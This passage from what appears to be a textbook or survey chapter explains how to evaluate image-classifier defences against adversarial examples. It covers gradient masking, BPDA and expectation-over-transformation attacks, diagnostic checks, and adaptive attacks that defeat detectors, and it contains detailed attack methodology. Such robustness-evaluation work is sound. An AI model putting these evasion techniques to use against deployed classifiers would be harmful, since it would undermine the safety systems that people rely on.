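The first break came in July 2016, when Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T before softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

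In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign attack. On MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The paper did not discuss the repaired JSMA, whose successes still count against distillation even though the fast gradient sign attack failed.

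Later that year, Carlini and Wagner ran their three new attacks on networks distilled at T = 100, and all three succeeded on every picture. Distillation raised the mean L2 distance to a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that it had added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over a picture still shifts each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

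Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature T, which is a good test for any defence with an adjustable strength. As T rose from 1 to 5 to 100, JSMA's success on MNIST fell from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. If distillation had been moving adversarial examples further away, the distances found by the new L2 attack should have grown with T, but their correlation with T was −0.05.

In their July paper, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack failed, because the reason may be superficial. Papernot and McDaniel accepted much of the criticism in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), agreeing that attackers could evade the defence and giving gradient masking as one reason. Their revised defence leaves the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs.

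### Testing by transfer

A transfer test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can reveal adversarial examples that a direct attack misses. The tester trains an undefended model on similar data, makes adversarial examples on it at several levels of confidence κ, and feeds them to the defended model. Carlini and Wagner broke distillation a second time this way, with κ at 40, and they recommend that every designer run both this test and a strong direct attack.

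High-confidence examples need larger changes to the input, so only those within the claimed limit count against the defence. If these examples fool the defended model more often than the direct attack does at the same limit, the direct attack is faulty. If they don't, the tester has learned less, because adversarial examples often fail to transfer between undefended models too.

Papernot and McDaniel used the test on their revised defence, using both defended and undefended models as sources. The transferred examples fooled the defended model about as often as direct attacks did, and they concluded that the revised defence was less likely to suffer from masking. Comparable rates rule out the pattern seen with the original version, but the rates would also be comparable if both kinds of attack were weak. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. It covered only MNIST, and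 a direct attack could still succeed with κ between 2 and 2.5.

### Gradient masking and its remedies

Distillation is one case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients do not help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, with a remedy for each.

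**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, or because the arithmetic breaks down as it did in distillation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the slope is zero. The attacker can get around this by approximating the backward pass, a technique that Athalye and colleagues call BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the pixel unchanged, with a slope of 1. The attack can then increase the pixel's value, and when it passes 0.65 the rounded value jumps to 0.7.

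The same trick works for any cleaning step whose output is close to its input, such as JPEG compression. For other steps, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles the real one. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. The substitution should be made only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also made it in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and failed completely on another.

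**Random gradients**, which the paper calls stochastic, come from defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the noise is independent from one gradient to the next, averaging 10 gradients reduces the noise by a factor of about 3, and averaging 100 by a factor of 10.

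**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in defences that process a picture through many repeated steps, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.8, about two ten-billionths of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows 80-million-fold. The attacker can avoid this by changing variables. Suppose the defence uses a long calculation g to replace each picture with the nearest one that an image generator h can produce. The attacker then searches over the generator's input z instead of over pixels. Since h(z) is already a picture the generator can produce, g should return it unchanged, so the attacker only has to compute a gradient through h, not g.

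When rounding is the cause, attacking the logits often solves the problem, as it did with distillation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step. Its method divides them by the gap between the top two, treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient, and multiplies by a factor t chosen to minimise rounding errors relative to the gradient. With two classes and an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, t is about 1.28, so a gap of 500 would become 1.28 before softmax. In the paper's tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave a stronger attack than either plain cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner penalty.

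### Masking in models with no defence

Ordinary training can also cause masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one mark, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the gradient was exactly zero. For a similar-looking mark, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the gradient was tiny but not zero. The researchers also attacked a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and the gradient at the first step was zero for all 1,000 test images.

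They then ran the same iterative attack with cross-entropy and with the gap between logits. These are the results for a ResNet-20 whose training set also included borderline marks:

| L∞ limit | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

At a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so an accuracy of 64.4% can only mean the attack failed. The figures at smaller limits come from the same faulty attack, so they are not evidence of robustness either. A tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack at 16/255 would have reported that the model was fairly robust.

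### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failed search. None should appear when the attack is competent, so a tester can look for them without knowing how the defence works.

| Warning sign | Diagnostic run | Result if the search works |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | Run a one-step and an iterative attack at the same limit | The iterative attack fools at least as many pictures |
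| An attack without gradients beats one with them | Add a transfer attack and one that only queries the model | The gradient attack fools at least as many pictures |
| An unlimited attack sometimes fails | Let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1 | Accuracy falls to 0% |
| Random sampling finds what the attack missed | Draw at least 100,000 random points within the limit around each picture that survived | No adversarial example turns up |
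| A larger limit doesn't help | Repeat the attack at a series of limits | Success rises steadily to 100% |

Running the attack with no distance limit takes little compute, and we know in advance what the result should be. Even a limit of 0.5 in L∞ is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every picture the same answer, so it can be right on at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally has no distance limit, so any failure in an ordinary run is a warning sign.

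Passing shows only that the search works under the conditions of the run. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classification. A 400-step attack with a large limit defeated all of them except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to masking. The paper also treats the other models' failure at large limits as evidence that their robustness at smaller limits is more likely to be real. This second inference is weaker, because an attack with a large limit can move until it reaches a region with good gradients, and a small limit may not let it get that far.

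The comparison with gradient-free attacks can also mislead. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised defence with an ordinary accuracy of 86.81%. AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which uses gradients, reduced this to 76.63%. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reduced it to 81.81%. The gradient attack did better, as it should, but the defence's randomness also hampers Square Attack by making it hard to tell whether a change helped or the defence's random choice did. The paper doesn't treat 76.63% as the worst case and suggests that a stronger attack may lower it.

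Some researchers now require such checks before reporting a result. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (October 2026), a study of quantum attention models, claims robustness for a model only if it passes four checks. All 50 cases passed, but each check used only one picture per case, and one of the four could hardly fail. It required the attack's loss to rise with the limit. The paper carries the best result from each smaller limit over to the larger ones, so the reported loss can never fall. The paper also reports the separate runs without this carry-over, and 5 of the 40 distinct runs broke the rule.

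Testers can also check the gradient directly by moving a picture slightly in some direction and comparing the measured change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025) does this in 10 random directions per picture for a filter-based defence on ImageNet. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the predicted and measured slopes mostly differed by 0.001 to 0.01. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask its gradients. Whether such a difference is small depends on the slope. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/388 of the gradient's length, or about 0.004 here. The difference should therefore be given as a share of the slope. This check is best for catching wrong or missing gradients, because even an accurate gradient can lead the attack into a local minimum.

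### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these ideas to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that argued for robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper stated.

| Defence | Test and limit | Masking | Accuracy under attack |
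|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 0.005* | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | Random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 9% |
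| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 0.005* | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | None found | 15% |

*L2 length divided by the number of pixels.

The designers' own results often contained a warning sign. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a direct attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model, which should not happen if the direct attack is working. Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30% by using an approximate backward pass. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%, because the encoded model had trained against a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

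The designers reported that random resizing and padding had 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small fixed set of random patterns. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested only against a one-step attack. Averaging 10 gradients per step defeated it.

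Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure of how a picture's neighbours are spread around it. Its inventors used it to recognise adversarial examples, though they did not propose it as a defence. They tried to evade detection by adding a term for the measure to the attack's objective, but never succeeded, even with no distance limit. The measure depends on which training pictures are nearest, and the gradient does not account for changes in that set. Athalye and colleagues left the term out and made high-confidence examples without considering the detector. The detector classified 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

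Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces each digit with the closest one that its image generator can produce. Carlini–Wagner attacks computed through this whole process had fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time at any distance. Searching over the generator's input found an adversarial example every time, with changes 1.46 times as large as on an undefended model. These examples would have defeated Defense-GAN if it found the closest digit exactly, but it only approximates that digit, and the error altered the examples enough that they stopped working. An attack using an approximate backward pass then succeeded 45% of the time. The limit in that test was equivalent to an ordinary L2 length of about 4, more than twice what the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on an undefended digit classifier, so the attack's failure in the other 55% of cases is little evidence about small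 changes.

The claims made for the two defences without masking were more modest. The designers of cascade adversarial training had tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not refute either paper's claims.

### Automatic checks on the search

Few testers ran all these diagnostics by hand, so *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned them into six automatic checks. Most of the checks cover what happens during the attack.

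| What to check | Sign of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the backward pass, or use logits |
| Stability of the loss | It changes by 10% or more on average over 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random points |
| Returned picture | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless picture | Keep the best picture found |
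| Convergence | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Stand-in model | The example fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unlimited attack | It fails | Change the loss |

The tester checks the gradient and the stability of the loss on about ten pictures before running the full attack, because a problem with either would waste the run. The tester does the next three checks after the attack. If those checks find no problem and the attack still fails, the tester runs the unlimited attack on another small sample.

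Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences whose original tests had been too weak. For defensive distillation, it flagged zero gradients and a failed unlimited attack. Switching the attack to logits cut accuracy from 95% to 1%. Another defence, which combines several networks, had been tested with only 10 attack steps, and increasing these to 100 cut its accuracy from 48% to zero. The highest remaining accuracy among the seven was 9%, for a network with a very noisy loss, and two indicators still flagged problems with that attack.

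They also ran an automatic attack, AutoPGD, with two different losses. One was cross-entropy. The other, DLR, is the gap between the correct logit and its highest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Neither was reliably better:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| A detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 3% | 68% |
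| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% |

Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal class scores for unusual pictures, so the divisor in DLR becomes extremely small. A tester who has learned from distillation to use DLR instead of cross-entropy could therefore overrate the other two defences. Running the attack with both losses and keeping the better result for each picture avoids this.

The indicators can be hard to interpret. On six recent defences, five of them from the public benchmark RobustBench, the unlimited attack failed on 2 to 10 of the 10 sampled pictures. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack that gets stuck far from the original picture may still have properly searched the area within 8/255 of it, so the published figures could be right, though they need support from a different attack. The absence of warnings is also inconclusive, because a stronger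 attack may still succeed, as Pintor and colleagues stress.

### Planting an adversarial example

A tester can also give the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended model so that every test picture certainly has an adversarial example within the limit, then see whether the attack finds it. For each picture, the tester does the following:

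1. Draw random points well inside the limit around the picture, and one or more points exactly on the limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network up to its last layer, which stays unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the picture and the inner points and one for the points on the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits are about as large as the original ones, because an attack may fail only when logits are very large or very small.
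5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the altered model.

Every point on the limit is now an adversarial example. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. The tester also tries about as many random points as the attack had steps. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Adding more inner points or moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted examples makes the test harder.

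Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on 13 published defences that stronger attacks can break. The original attacks failed the test in 11 cases. One of these defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had not been broken before. Its original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted example every time and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

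Detectors need two versions of the test, because an attack could pass by ignoring a detector that rarely flags anything. In the normal version, the planted examples escape detection, while in the inverted version the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. An attack can't do that reliably unless it takes the detector into account. One attack on a detector scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of a normal picture scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

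The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack was sound, but the researchers had set it to move away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one. On pictures the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The altered model classifies every starting picture correctly, so the test did not reveal this error. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test hard enough.

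A low score doesn't mean that the defence works or that the attack is useless. In four cases, an improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test, which suggests that a stronger attack exists. A high score shows that the attack can find one kind of planted example in a model that shares almost all of its layers with the real one. This is more relevant than ranking high on other models, as in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, because a defence can disable an attack that works well elsewhere.

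The test assumes that the model ends in an ordinary linear layer, so designers of other kinds of model have to build their own version. *Auto-ART* (April 2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure for diagnosing masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It also describes masking in recent defences, including some that use certain settings of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. It reports that the software used to test defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model had been computing the gradients incorrectly.

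## Designing an attack for a particular defence

An attack with good gradients and plenty of iterations can still fail because the defence blocks something specific to that attack. Carlini argued in 2018 that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail, however powerful it is, without making the model harder to fool. The failure of existing attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the tester has to study the finished defence and build an attack for it.

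### A rule that catches every standard example

In the two-pixel model from earlier, the target class starts 5 logits behind and gains 5 for each unit of L2 distance. Suppose a designer adds a rule that rejects every input whose top two logits differ by less than 1. With κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner attack stops where the two classes tie, at a distance of 1. The rule therefore rejects everything the attack produces, and the designer could truthfully report 100% detection of a well-known strong attack.

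With κ just above 1, the attack continues until the target class leads by more than 1, which gets it past the rule at a distance of about 1.2. The only other change it needs is a c of at least 0.48 instead of 0.4. The rule makes the model 20% harder to fool, a far smaller gain than one would expect from the detection rate, and it also rejects every harmless input close to the boundary.

A rule like this can guarantee detection within a given distance if the designer derives the threshold from a limit on how fast the logits can change. In the two-pixel model, the lead changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. An attacker who starts on the correct side of the boundary and moves a distance ε can therefore gain a lead of at most 5ε on the wrong side, so a threshold of 5ε rejects every adversarial example within ε, whatever attack produced it. The threshold is 2.5 for ε = 0.5 and 6 for ε = 1.2,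 but a threshold of 6 also rejects the original picture, whose lead is only 5.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to real networks and has the same drawback. Ordinary networks have no useful overall bound on how fast their logits change, so the researchers estimate the rate near each input, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the perturbation limit, but the guarantee covered only 62–82% of them. At an L2 limit of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of harmless pictures. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%.

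Results against fixed attacks also distort comparisons between defences. If a new defence scores 90% against fixed attacks and an older one scores 10% against attacks designed for it, the new one is not necessarily 80 points better. Carlini called this kind of comparison the most common in the literature.

### The procedure

A tester can build an attack for a particular defence in five steps:

1. List every part of the defence that affects the final answer, including cleaning steps, detectors, thresholds and random choices.
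2. Write down the condition for defeating all the parts at once.
3. Turn the condition into a loss that gradient descent can minimise.
4. Attack the complete defence, and count successes by its actual answers, not by the value of the loss.
5. Make adversarial examples on a similar undefended model, or on a separately trained copy of the defence, and try them on the defended model. If they do better than the direct attack at the same distance, return to step 3.

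The first step can take the most time if the defence has to be rebuilt. In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the seven that came without code. For the nine ICLR defences discussed in the previous section, rebuilding took five times as long as the security evaluation.

For a classifier with a detector, let f be the Carlini–Wagner penalty for failing to reach the target class, g the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it rejects an input. The attack succeeds if

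max( f(x′), g(x′) − τ ) ≤ 0.

Replacing any negative term with zero before adding the two terms ensures that the sum reaches zero only when the attack has met both conditions. Otherwise, a very low detector score could make the sum negative while the classifier still gave the right answer.

If the attack fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the components meant to provide security and attacking what is left. If that model still looks robust, some incidental component is probably interfering with the attack. For a randomised defence, the tester can first fix the random choices to a single value, get the attack working, then restore the randomness gradually. A new attack also needs to be tested on models known to be weak, since it is easy to design one that would never work on anything.

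### Joining a classifier to a detector

Two of the ten detectors in the 2017 study show how the procedure works. Grosse's is a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and the one by Zhitao Gong and colleagues is a separate network trained to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner trained both on examples from their own attack. On MNIST, Gong's detector caught 98% of new examples from an oblivious attack, about as many as Grosse's.

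Grosse's detector is already one of the classifier's classes, so the standard attack on the defended network was enough to defeat it. Gong's detector is a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into a single function G. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for class i, and D(x) the detector's logit, which is positive if the detector flags the picture. Then

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i, and

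G(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for one extra class, "adversarial".

Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 3 and 0. If D is 0.4, the extra class has a logit of 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the highest. If D is −0.4, its logit is 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the first class still has the highest. This works as long as the highest ordinary logit is positive. An input that G assigns to the target class is therefore misclassified as that class by the original classifier and is not flagged by the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. It succeeded every time on MNIST, at a mean distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a detector. On CIFAR-10, the detectors increased the distance by less than 5%.

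Many other functions would give the same winning class, but gradient descent would work poorly on some of them. For example, multiplying D by 1,000 would not change any of the detector's decisions, but it would make the extra logit a thousand times as sensitive to small changes in the picture. This would cause the same problem with the constant c as probability-based penalties do, so Carlini and Wagner kept G mostly linear.

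Their first attack on another detector failed for this reason. Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed classifying each picture many times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and rejecting the picture if the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner replaced D with this variation minus its threshold, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures. The variation is calculated from probabilities rather than logits, so its slope changed too much for any single c to work.

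They then dropped G and changed the loss. They took several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and summed the usual logit penalty over all of them. If every copy gives the target class by a safe margin, copies with other random sets of units switched off will probably give it too, so the predictions will hardly vary. This attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. A tester who stopped at the first attempt could have reported that the detector mostly resisted an adaptive attack made with full knowledge of the defence.

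The balance between classifier and detector still matters in current work. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) propose a detector that combines the size of a picture's logits, the closeness of the decision boundary, and the stability of the prediction when the picture is flipped or cropped. They attacked it on ImageNet with 40 steps and an L∞ limit of 4/255. At each step, they scaled the classifier's and detector's gradients to the same length, then multiplied the detector's by a weight λ. The table gives the share of pictures that were both misclassified and undetected, with the threshold set so that the detector rejected 5% of ordinary pictures.

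| Weight λ on the detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (detector ignored) | 77.0% | 16.3% |
| 0.25 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 21.6% |

On ResNet-50, an attack with λ = 4 does much worse than one that ignores the detector. If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, the detector's gradient dominates whenever λ is above 1, which probably explains the poor result. Gursoy and Mansard searched over λ and concluded that their detector is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

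They also reported the two parts of the attack separately. At the best λ for each network, the attack fooled the classifier on at least 99.7% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, so almost all the remaining failures were due to detection. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting attack success because a detector can otherwise appear effective when the attack was too weak to fool the classifier.

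### The ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors at up to three levels of attacker knowledge. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the oblivious attack fails and the full-knowledge attack succeeds. An attacker who succeeds without knowing about the detector does not need a copy of it, and one who fails with full knowledge would also fail with less. The distances in the table are mean L2 changes, which were 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

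| Detector | Oblivious attack | Full knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: distance 2.26 | 98% success |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: distance 2.31 | Same as Grosse |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: distance 0.227 | MNIST: 84% success, or 98% with larger changes |
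| Principal components of the picture | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Broken | Not reported |
| Classifier given fewer components | Not reported | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network | Not reported |
| Principal components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms on MNIST; 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Statistical test on sets of pictures | No detection on either | Not needed | Not needed |
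| Density of inner features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: distance 3.81 | Succeeds at the same distance |
| Dropout | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distance 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 90% success, or 98% at distance 4.23 |
| Blurring | MNIST: 80% of κ = 0 examples undone | No increase in distance | Not reported |

The detectors that use a second network did worst. On CIFAR-10, the approaches of Grosse and Gong could catch 70% of oblivious attacks only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures. The detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. It did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, even when the attacker did not take the detector into account. An attack on the joint function G then fooled both the classifier and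 the detector, with changes that were 34% larger than without the detector but still invisible.

Three of the methods use principal component analysis, which describes data as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the training set. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the edge of the image, which mainly make up those patterns. These pixels are almost always exactly 0 in real digits, but typical adversarial images make them slightly positive. The detector therefore relied on a quirk of the dataset, and on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images. On MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the weights on the first patterns.

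Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues instead gave the classifier only the leading principal components of each image, so that an attacker could not exploit the rest. Keeping 25 of the 784 made their network nearly three times as hard to fool. But they used a fully connected network, a simple design without the image-processing layers of a convolutional network. An ordinary undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, robustness did not improve. Comparing the defence only with an undefended fully connected network would have hidden this.

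The density method, also by Feinman and colleagues, compares the output of the last hidden layer with its outputs for training pictures of the same class. The detector rejects a picture if few of these are close by. On CIFAR-10 this had no chance of working, because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the pictures they came from. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their attack,

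max( −log KDE(x′) − ε, 0 ),

where KDE is the density and ε is the median of −log KDE on the training set. The penalty disappears once the altered digit looks more typical than half of the training digits. They first ran the standard attack, then started again from its result with the extra penalty, so that each stage could have its own value of c. The attack worked, but the mean distance rose to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes. The attacker did not need the defender's data, since a separate 5% of the training set was enough to estimate the density.

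Dropout gave the most protection on CIFAR-10, where the attack had to change images about five times as much as it did without a defence. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. They attributed the gain to its randomness, which makes fooling the defended network about as hard as making adversarial examples that transfer between networks. The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still imperceptible.

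Results on MNIST were a poor guide to results on CIFAR-10. Most defences that increased the distance on MNIST increased it much less on CIFAR-10, and the density method went from one of the strongest to useless. Carlini and Wagner ask designers to test on more than one dataset and to report at least the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 1% of ordinary pictures. An overall accuracy of 60% could describe either a useful detector that catches many attacks with no false alarms or a useless one that rejects most inputs.

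### Keeping two gradients from conflicting

Most attacks on detectors still minimised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and λ times the detector's score. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often fails. The attack may use up its distance budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. They call this perturbation waste. A λ that suits the end of the search may also be wrong at the start, so sometimes no fixed value works.

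In the two-pixel model, changes δ₁ and δ₂ raise the target's lead by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. If they also raise a detector's score by δ₂, and the original picture is just below the detector's threshold, minimising the weighted sum moves the picture in the direction (3, 4 − λ). With λ = 1 the direction is (3, 3), which raises the target's lead but also sets off the detector. With λ = 8 it is (3, −4), which lowers both the score and the lead, so the attack never reaches the target class. Only λ = 4 gives (3, 0), which raises the lead without changing the score. A tester would have to search for that value, and on a real network it would change from step to step.

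Bryniarski and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the search. Selective gradient descent follows the classifier's gradient until the model gives the target class, then follows the detector's, and switches back whenever the model stops giving that class, so no step works on a condition the picture already meets. But if the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. In the two-pixel example, the classifier's direction is (3, 4) and the detector depends only on the second pixel, so the attack drops the second component and moves along (3, 0). It reaches the boundary at a distance of 5/3 without raising the detector's score.

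They tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken. One plants weak spots in the classifier so that attacks move towards them and leave a recognisable pattern. Another uses the activity of the classifier's dense layers, and a third compares the classifier with a second one that is given a transformed picture. The fourth, adapted from methods for finding hidden messages in images, uses differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows how often an attack reached a randomly chosen target class undetected, with an L∞ limit of 0.01 and a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary pictures.

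| Detector | Designers' own attack | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weak spots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Second classifier | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

With the more usual limit of 0.031, every attack the researchers ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. The fourth result is slightly less direct, because the researchers replaced the detector's final stage with a small neural network. It shows that the pixel statistics are unreliable, but they did not attack the exact original system.

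The orthogonal attack did less than half as well as the selective one on the dense-layer detector, so it is not always better, and a tester should run both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, since a new defence may need a different attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), whose detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, combines the orthogonal attack with a weighted sum at three values of λ. Against the weighted sum, the detector on its own kept a robust accuracy of only 21–23% at a 5% false-alarm rate. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses four attacks that target the classifier and detector together, one of them with the Carlini–Wagner logit penalty. It tests every version of the detector on the same images with the same random starting points, so luck in the attack cannot explain a difference between versions.

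### A plausibility check on detector claims

Some claims about detectors look doubtful even before anyone runs an attack. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on a picture x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered picture within ε of x.

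The new classifier works as follows on an input x̂:

1. Run the detector, and if it does not reject x̂, return its answer.
2. Otherwise, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the detector's answer for that input.

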